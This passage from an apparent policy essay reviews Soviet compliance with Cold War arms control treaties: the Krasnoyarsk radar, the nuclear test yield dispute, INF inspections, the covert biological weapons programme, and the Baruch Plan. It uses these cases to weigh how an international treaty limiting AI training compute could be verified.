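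Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and agreed, in a letter to President Bush, to dismantle the radar. In October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids," had openly violated the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Some critics, apparently in the military, had complained that the government was forgetting Soviet interests. Shevardnadze answered that it was saving the treaty and clearing the way for an agreement on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union demolished the station, which had never operated.

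Podvig and Woolf consider the radar's military significance questionable. They think the dispute ended well because both sides could see the facts and wanted more arms control, particularly START. The United States had told Moscow that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. During the dispute, it had also kept the ABM Treaty in force and signed the INF Treaty.

For anyone hoping to rely on treaties, the reason for the violation is more worrying than the radar itself. The Soviet Union could have legally gotten the coverage it wanted, but it broke the treaty because the illegal way was cheaper. A treaty partner may cheat just because one ministry wants to protect its budget and nobody in the government stops it, even if there is no plan to gain a decisive lead.

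### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union began observing this limit in 1976, along with the same limit in a companion treaty on non-military explosions, such as those for digging canals. Because nobody can predict the size of a nuclear explosion exactly, the treaties allowed for one or two slight, unintended excesses a year.

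American analysts soon began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established fact and as a warning against signing agreements without ironclad verification.

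The accusations depended on a conversion from earthquake-like waves to explosive power. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how it worked. Seismic stations around the world recorded the waves from an explosion, and analysts calculated its magnitude M from their height. They then estimated its yield q in kilotons from

M = A + B log q + b.

The constants A and B come from explosions of known size. The last term, b, corrects for differences in the rock beneath each test site.

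The Americans had derived their constants from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock lies beneath both sites and weakens the waves passing through it. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries waves much better, so the same explosion registers as larger there. An analyst who leaves out b will arrive at a yield of

q′ = q × 10^(b/B),

which is too high whenever b is positive. A test in Alaska in 1965 had already shown how large the error could be. Its true yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300, or 3.75 times as much.

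In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. To avoid underestimating the tests, they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Half the correction reduces the factor of error to its square root. If the Kazakh site had differed from Nevada as much as the Alaskan one did, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still have looked like one of about 290 kilotons (150 × √3.75).

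With the best estimate of the correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had stayed within the limit. The seven largest explosions up to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the government was testing up to a limit it meant to keep. Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that American claims of Soviet cheating were incorrect and came from a failure to allow for the geology.

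Officials also misread the random error in their yield estimates. They said the estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the Soviets could not control the error, which was just as likely to push the measurement to 600 or more as down to 150 or less.

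Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates of yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it. They can calculate the yield from how fast the cable is crushed. The method requires access to the test site and advance notice of the explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests.

In 1988 the two countries tried out the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each country's test site. Dozens of Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the American one. CORRTEX reportedly measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of measurement that Washington had dismissed as unreliable, measured it at 140. The American negotiator insisted that the test was clearly below the limit, and he was probably right, since the CORRTEX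 readings were within the method's normal error of 30%. But Washington had refused to give Soviet tests much the same benefit of the doubt.

The experiment and an exchange of data on older tests let the Americans check their formula against Soviet explosions of known size. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the tests a "likely" violation and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some had exceeded the limit. The two governments signed new verification rules in June, both legislatures approved them unanimously, and the treaty finally took effect in December.

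Van der Vink and Paine also argue that American officials exaggerated the doubts in order to delay a complete test ban, which they opposed. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan with Soviet scientists. But the argument has some support from the other side. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because discussing them left less time to work on a ban. The correction for geology is valid whatever the officials' motives were.

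An AI treaty could run into the same problem. Inspectors who estimate the size of a foreign training run from a data centre's electricity use, for example, would have to assume how efficient its chips are. If they overestimated that efficiency, every run near the limit could look like a violation.

### Inspections under the INF Treaty

Unlike the earlier limits, the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy weapons that it had recently built and deployed. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and both sides finished in May 1991, within the three years allowed.

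American and Soviet inspectors checked this in person. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year during the first three years, and both used all 60. After an inspection team named a site, the hosts had nine hours to take the team there. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to inspect it with tape measures, scales and torches. If something looked wrong and the hosts could not explain it, the inspectors could ask for a Polaroid photograph. The hosts took it with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a copy.

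The hardest task was telling two Soviet missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, a long-range missile with one. The first stages of the two missiles were physically similar, and both missiles travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviet Union wanted to keep making SS-25s at a factory in Votkinsk, where it had also assembled the SS-20, and to base them at former SS-20 sites. The Americans feared that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

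FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They checked every departing railway car that was big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so an X-ray of the canister could show which missile was inside. The inspectors could also have a canister opened for viewing eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights to watch the gates of a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

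Inspectors at the missile bases counted neutrons to tell missiles with three warheads from missiles with one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the two give off different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors at a converted base could then measure each canister from the outside and compare the result with these benchmarks. If it differed by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister. Even if every reading was normal, the inspectors could have one canister opened at random.

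These methods revealed very little about the design of the SS-25, which probably made them easier for Moscow to accept. They still caused friction, as in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides were arguing about whether the American X-ray machine was ready for use. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied some of its allies with SS-23s, a type of missile that the INF Treaty banned, before signing the treaty, and had not told the Americans. American officials saw this as bad faith. The treaty bound only the two superpowers, so the allies did not have to destroy their missiles. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were among the states that later chose to destroy their short-range missiles, without INF inspections. The SS-23s supplied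 to allies were few compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the neutron measurements as the kind of test that AI lacks. Experts on both sides could check a physical reading against an agreed standard, but no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits chips, because inspectors can count them.

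### Two readings of the same record

American hawks saw a pattern of cheating in these cases. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press article from the 1980s, quotes Robert Jastrow, a space scientist who supported the Strategic Defense Initiative. He claimed that the Soviets had begun testing anti-aircraft missiles at altitudes where no aircraft flies "before the ink was dry" on SALT I. On this view, Krasnoyarsk was part of an effort to build the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited. In *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, Fisher (1989) argued that Soviet work on missile defence had barely slowed after 1972 and that Moscow should admit this, as it had admitted the radar violation.

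Arms-control scholars mostly accept that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they judge the importance of a violation by whether it changes the military balance before the other side can respond. By that standard, the radar mattered little. Podvig and Woolf also note that the accusation helped the Reagan administration defend its own missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty.

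The hawks were right that Soviet denials were very unreliable. Moscow stuck to its story about the radar for years, even after its own officials had written that the Americans were correct. But the larger pattern the hawks alleged depended partly on the 150-kiloton accusations, which now look mistaken, and by 1986 the CIA had found an innocent military purpose for the radar. The scholars' reading fits the nuclear evidence better. However, that evidence concerns limits on large objects and explosions, which are hard to hide, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons, where hiding a programme was much easier.

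The table leaves out START I, which did not take effect until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

| Verdict | Commitment | Soviet conduct | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Moved its tests underground | Still observed in 1991 |
| Kept | Outer Space Treaty and Non-Proliferation Treaty | No established violation | Still in force in 1991 |
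| Kept | SALT I limits on launchers | No sign of forces far above the limits | Replaced by the SALT II pledges |
| Kept, despite accusations | 150-kiloton test limit | Tested up to about the limit | Joint experiment in 1988, ratification in 1990 |
| Kept | INF Treaty's destruction of missiles | Destroyed 1,846 missiles | Completed in May 1991 |
| Disputed | 1963 rule on radioactive debris | Some underground tests leaked across borders, as did American ones | Never formally settled |
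| Disputed | SALT II rules on telemetry and new missiles | Encrypted test data and deployed the SS-25 | Reagan dropped the limits in 1986 |
| Disputed | INF Treaty, missiles held by allies | Did not disclose SS-23s that it had supplied | The allies destroyed them separately |
| Broken | Testing moratorium, a promise and not a treaty | Resumed tests in 1961 with almost no notice | The United States resumed too |
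| Broken | ABM Treaty's rule on radar locations | Built the Krasnoyarsk radar inland and denied the violation | Admitted in 1989 and demolished |

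## How did the Soviet Union break the ban on biological weapons?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a large expansion of the weapons programme that the convention would ban. The secret programme ran until the country collapsed. The programme is a much stronger example than the Krasnoyarsk radar for anyone who doubts that a rival would keep an AI treaty. American satellites found the radar during construction, but Western governments had no firm proof of the biological programme until a scientist defected in 1989.

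### A treaty without inspections

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon ended the American programme that November, and the US military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union at first insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and American and Soviet diplomats then settled the text between themselves. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that they removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft.

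The Soviets would not accept inspections, and the Americans and British preferred a treaty without inspections to one without the Soviet Union. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, also blames American haste. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted almost any biological weapons treaty finished quickly, to clear the way for SALT I. No other Western state would co-sponsor the American text until diplomats had revised it. The United States had already given up these weapons, so it had little to lose, and even a promise that nobody could check may have looked like a gain.

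Whether the convention allows a biological agent depends heavily on its intended use. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* forbids biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies their type and amount. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out what it was for. The convention also did not require parties to declare what they held, so there was no starting figure to check.

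A party that suspected another of cheating could ask it for consultations. If those failed, the accuser could complain to the UN Security Council, which could open an investigation. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member and could veto any investigation. Sweden and several non-aligned states tried and failed to keep the veto out of the fact-finding stage. Sims found that no party had complained to the Council by 2001. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the United States was funding illegal work in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) treats that complaint as part of a disinformation campaign.

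The Soviet Union could have left the convention legally with three months' notice. It stayed in and cheated, which kept the other parties disarmed and unprepared.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. By the late 1960s it was small and unproductive, and some officers wanted to close it. In 1971 the leadership approved an expansion to revive it with genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then developing.

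Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an enterprise the government founded in April 1974. It was officially civilian, but its first head was a major general in the reserves. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the enterprise answered to a secret directorate of the General Staff. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at research institutes, pilot plants and factories. The country already had a large industry making drugs and food supplements from microbes, so a new enterprise in the field attracted little attention. Biopreparat also made vaccines and antibiotics, and by the late 1980s it controlled their production for the whole country.

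The Soviet programme had factories that could switch to making biological weapons if war was coming. The one at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants across the programme, which also included sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. In all, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

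The Soviet Union hid a very large violation for a long time, but it did not gain a decisive military lead over the United States. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents for use in weapons, and its scientists had made some microbes resistant to antibiotics, but the stockpiles still held older, unmodified strains. The weapons were spray tanks and bomblets for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. Europe and China were likelier targets.

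### Why Soviet leaders went ahead

The documents on the decision are still secret. Most of what historians know comes from former Biopreparat scientists, whose security clearance was too low for them to learn the leadership's reasons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many of them for their 2012 history.

Two men pushed for the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology after the government had banned modern genetics for decades in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. His ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, who had to defend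 it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, officials pursuing their own interests seem to have met little resistance from above. The General Staff also had military reasons for wanting biological weapons. It thought that the United States was ahead in the arms race, worried about the size of China's population, and liked the idea of weapons that no enemy knew about and so could not prepare for. Zilinskas adds that the programme had a good chance of staying secret.

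It is harder to establish how far Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told all the scientists that it was. Nixon had let reporters watch the destruction of American stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories, though he complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet theory was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans were not cheating, but they may not have told the people making decisions.

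The American government had helped create this suspicion. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing after 1969. They ended the deception in mid-1971, before the convention was ready. Bangor Daily News (2012) reported that the 2012 history suggests these messages may have led the Soviets to expand anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former officials, and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen, from 1986 to 1992, never mention the deception.

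Both claims could be true, if the messages affected how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they cheated. Fear of American cheating probably served more to justify the programme than to cause it. If the fear had been the main cause, a treaty that gave the Soviets better access to American laboratories might have removed it. But such access would not sway a government that wants the weapons anyway, and the other parties would need access to that government's sites.

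### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The source was Compound 19, a military biological facility inside the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known the cause. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. When the news leaked abroad that autumn, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

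By 1981 the United States had used its right to consultations three times and received the same account each time. Sims calls this a "dialogue of the deaf". In March 1980 the parties had agreed that any of them could call a meeting of experts from all member states, but the United States did not ask for one.

In 1988, two Soviet physicians presented the false explanation in the United States, describing 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) write in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

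In 1992 and 1993, the Russian authorities let investigators work in Sverdlovsk. The investigators did not have the hospital records, so they relied on a government list for compensating families, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April 1979. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, animals had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 km away.

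The team worked out that the release happened on Monday 2 April. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, and the classes began that day. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. The team estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

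This ruled out the meat story but did not by itself prove a violation. Officials at the compound said they had been developing a vaccine, which the convention allows. Meselson and colleagues left open what the compound had been doing. The programme continued after the accident. The military closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk.

### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas dates this to March). He could tell the British what the work was for, which they could not learn from satellite photographs or wind records.

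Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents on the Kremlin's reaction. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Gorbachev an account of the programme that left out a great deal.

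On 1 August, Shevardnadze told the US Secretary of State, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Less than a year earlier, Shevardnadze had admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation to the Soviet parliament. Leitenberg writes that Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme too. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the two men as many as fifteen times up to July 1991 to close it, without success.

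In January 1991, the Soviet Union let British and American experts tour four sites, where they found spotless production tanks and laboratories stripped of equipment. Their hosts denied any work on biological weapons, but the tour made the experts more suspicious.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, came to the United States in 1992 and confirmed how large the programme was. Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the violation and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run the programme in their posts. In September 1992, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Western aid for converting the civilian plants gave outsiders access to them, but the three main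 military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

### Why the biological ban failed when most nuclear limits held

The lack of inspections can only partly explain the Soviet violation. SALT I and the ABM Treaty had no on-site inspections either, and the Soviet Union kept most of their limits, but satellites could check those limits. There was no comparable way to check compliance with the biological weapons ban, so the lack of inspectors mattered much more.

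It is also unclear how much inspectors would have found. The experts who visited in 1991 already had a defector's testimony, but their Soviet hosts still had time to clean up the sites. Surprise visits, like those under the INF Treaty, would have made the clean-up harder. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed verification agreement for the convention. According to NTI, American officials thought it would put biodefence research and trade secrets at risk without stopping a determined cheat. The 1991 visits give this argument some support, but they also show that visitors can learn something from a cleaned-up site. Regular inspections would at least have made a programme of 40 to 50 sites harder to hide.

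Dual-use plants were a bigger obstacle. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory could tell a permitted missile from a forbidden one by the length of a stage, but measuring a fermenter doesn't show whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon. Only the Biopreparat part of the programme had civilian cover, though. The military institutes, including the one at Sverdlovsk, relied on secrecy and the right to do defensive research.

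The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people in large buildings that satellites could photograph, but those buildings looked like legal ones. It was therefore hard to detect mostly because of dual use again. People often say that biological weapons are hard to detect because they leave small traces, but this is true only of the material, less than a gram of which killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk.

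The programme outlived its exposure because getting caught had few consequences. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, Washington had warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START. It complained about biological weapons in private, perhaps to avoid weakening Gorbachev, and President Bush signed START I in July 1991 while Moscow was still denying the programme. The limited consequences explain less about the original decision, because the leaders of 1971 expected to keep the programme secret.

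The prospect of an American buildup also did little to deter the Soviet Union from breaking the biological ban. A Soviet government that built too many missiles could expect the Americans to build more as well. But Nixon had given up biological weapons unconditionally, so Soviet planners had little reason to fear that the United States would return to them. Anyone in Moscow who believed that the Americans were already cheating had even less reason to comply.

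### What carries over to AI

Under an AI treaty, too, permitted and forbidden work would take place in the same buildings. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a model above the treaty's limit, and one with millions of users can justify owning them as easily as Biopreparat could justify owning fermenters.

A large data centre is much easier to spot than a fermenter. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 21 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling. Sverdlovsk showed that finding the building is not enough. But a limit on training compute has another advantage over the biological ban, because it restricts the amount of computing regardless of its purpose. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been running can calculate the largest training run it could have completed, whatever its owner says the chips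 were for.

This advantage does not apply to work that needs few chips. Diplomats dropped the ban on biological research in 1971, but MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods. A government could hide that research among ordinary computer science, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work among vaccine work. The draft also has a version of the Security Council problem, because the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory.

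Defectors would be a less dependable source of warning about AI than they were about biological weapons. A covert AI project could probably manage with far fewer people than Biopreparat, so fewer might talk, although a treaty could protect and reward those who did. The more serious problem is that they might come forward too late. Pasechnik came forward fifteen years after Biopreparat's founding, and the West withstood the delay because the weapons never gave Moscow a decisive lead. At the pace of the past decade, the compute used to train frontier AI would double every six months.

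## Why did the Soviet Union sign some agreements and refuse others?

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons only after the drafters removed inspections. The proposals in two earlier negotiations still included inspections. The 1946 talks on atomic energy never produced an agreement, and the talks on nuclear testing ended in 1963 with a ban that did not cover underground tests.

### The Baruch Plan

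In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, control raw uranium, and license and inspect other activities, such as research reactors. A dangerous plant run by anyone but the authority would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would rarely have to work out what a plant was for.

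The steps had a fixed order. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. States would also agree on punishments for violators. Once all this was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over what it knew about producing them.

Baruch also wanted to prevent any state from vetoing these punishments in the UN Security Council. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for long debates. He had taken most of the plan from a State Department report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, that report deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

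A state without the bomb had good reasons to object. It would have to stop its own bomb programme and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States was still armed. If the deal collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and would also know where the Soviet uranium was. Even if the deal succeeded, the United States would still have engineers who had built a bomb. Most UN members were also closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against a hostile majority.

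Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps reversed. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then set up a system of control. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram and complained that it obscured the basic issue, inspection. The United States was unwilling to give up the bomb first, partly because it was demobilising its army quickly and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

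Better terms might not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

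Moscow changed its wording in November 1946, when Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification of any kind. But Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, reports that Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants, with no inspectors stationed in the country, and that their proposals virtually ignored secret plants. In December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

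*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union refused the plan because it thought the terms would lock in American dominance, and warns that rivals will not see a similar AI proposal as fair. This seems right about the terms, though Gromyko's recollection suggests that Stalin would have refused fairer terms too.

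### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

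Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. An invented example shows why science could not have settled the matter. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union and inspectors chose among them at random. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 28% and 55%. Even seven inspections could miss every test, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much the inspectors could spy while they were there.

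Opponents of a complete ban could also point out that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity produces a much weaker seismic signal. They could assume ideal rock and a cheater who hid every other trace, then insist that any remaining possibility of cheating was too much. Supporters could reply that digging such a cavity and containing the explosion would be very hard. The treaty that the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

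### What else the inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because they worry about spying. The inspections that prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually both gain by agreeing to avoid one. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because enough inspection would expose any cheating.

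In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Let τ be the chance that the watcher notices an attempt in a given period. It has to be at least τ₁, the level at which cheating is no longer worth trying. It also has to stay below τ₂, the level at which the watcher has learned so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs

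τ₁ ≤ τ ≤ τ₂,

and if τ₁ is higher than τ₂, no amount of inspection will work. τ₁ is high when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapons would shift the balance of power a lot. τ₂ is low when the inspected sites hold other secrets. If satellites and spies can reach τ₁ on their own, nobody needs inspectors and the problem goes away.

US–Soviet talks in 1964 on freezing the arms race failed, and Coe and Vaynman credit the success of the similar SALT I talks to satellites that had since become available. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could lose track of, so it needed inspectors. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology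 and radar.

The second round produced much narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

A government may therefore resist inspectors without hiding a violation. Saddam Hussein obstructed them in Iraq even though he had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. He feared that inspections of his palaces and his security service would help the Americans overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated the inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China refused intrusive inspections of its data centres, other governments could easily mistake the refusal for evidence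 of a violation.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This assumes that complying with the limits does not weaken a state's ability to respond. That is doubtful for AI, because a country that had closed its frontier laboratories for five years would probably need longer to catch up than one that had never signed.

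Jane Vaynman developed the theory further with Tristan Volpe. According to Daley's summary, they ask whether an outsider can tell forbidden items from permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. A missile silo poses little difficulty on either count. A fermenter is difficult on both, because the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The two problems make each other worse, because inspectors have to look more closely when the items look alike, and a closer look exposes more when ordinary companies use them widely.

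The great powers had the same difficulty between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman report that these countries limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have been able to tell which kind a factory was making, but Britain did not want anyone to see how few military supplies it had left.

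### Agreements that ask for little

Some political scientists doubt that a good compliance record proves much. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states usually comply because most agreements are shallow, meaning that they require little change from what states would have done anyway. A deeper agreement gives a state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment to deter violations.

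Much of the Soviet record fits this pattern. According to Podvig and Woolf, some of the missile limits that the Soviet Union kept in the 1970s were shallow. The ban on biological weapons was shallow for the United States but very deep for the Soviet Union, which had just decided to expand its programme. The ban had almost no means of enforcement, and the Soviet Union broke it. The INF Treaty was also deep, and the Soviet Union kept it, but with American inspectors at the factory gate and its own government badly wanting better relations.

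A halt to frontier AI would be about as deep as agreements get. The Soviet Union's good record on launcher limits is therefore little reason to expect compliance with a halt, and the INF Treaty is a better guide. Daley's proposal to declare large training runs without capping them is much shallower, so it should be easier to comply with but would change less.

Cameron (2020) suggests in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. They worried that such challenges could make war between them more likely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the clearest case, because it restricted other countries without limiting either superpower's arsenal. Washington and Beijing might have the same motive, since they would be in charge under both MIRI's treaty and Plan A.

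### Scoring 31 agreements

Case studies can pick the examples that suit them. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, took a broader approach at a two-day research event in April 2026. They scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

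- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically, or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight.

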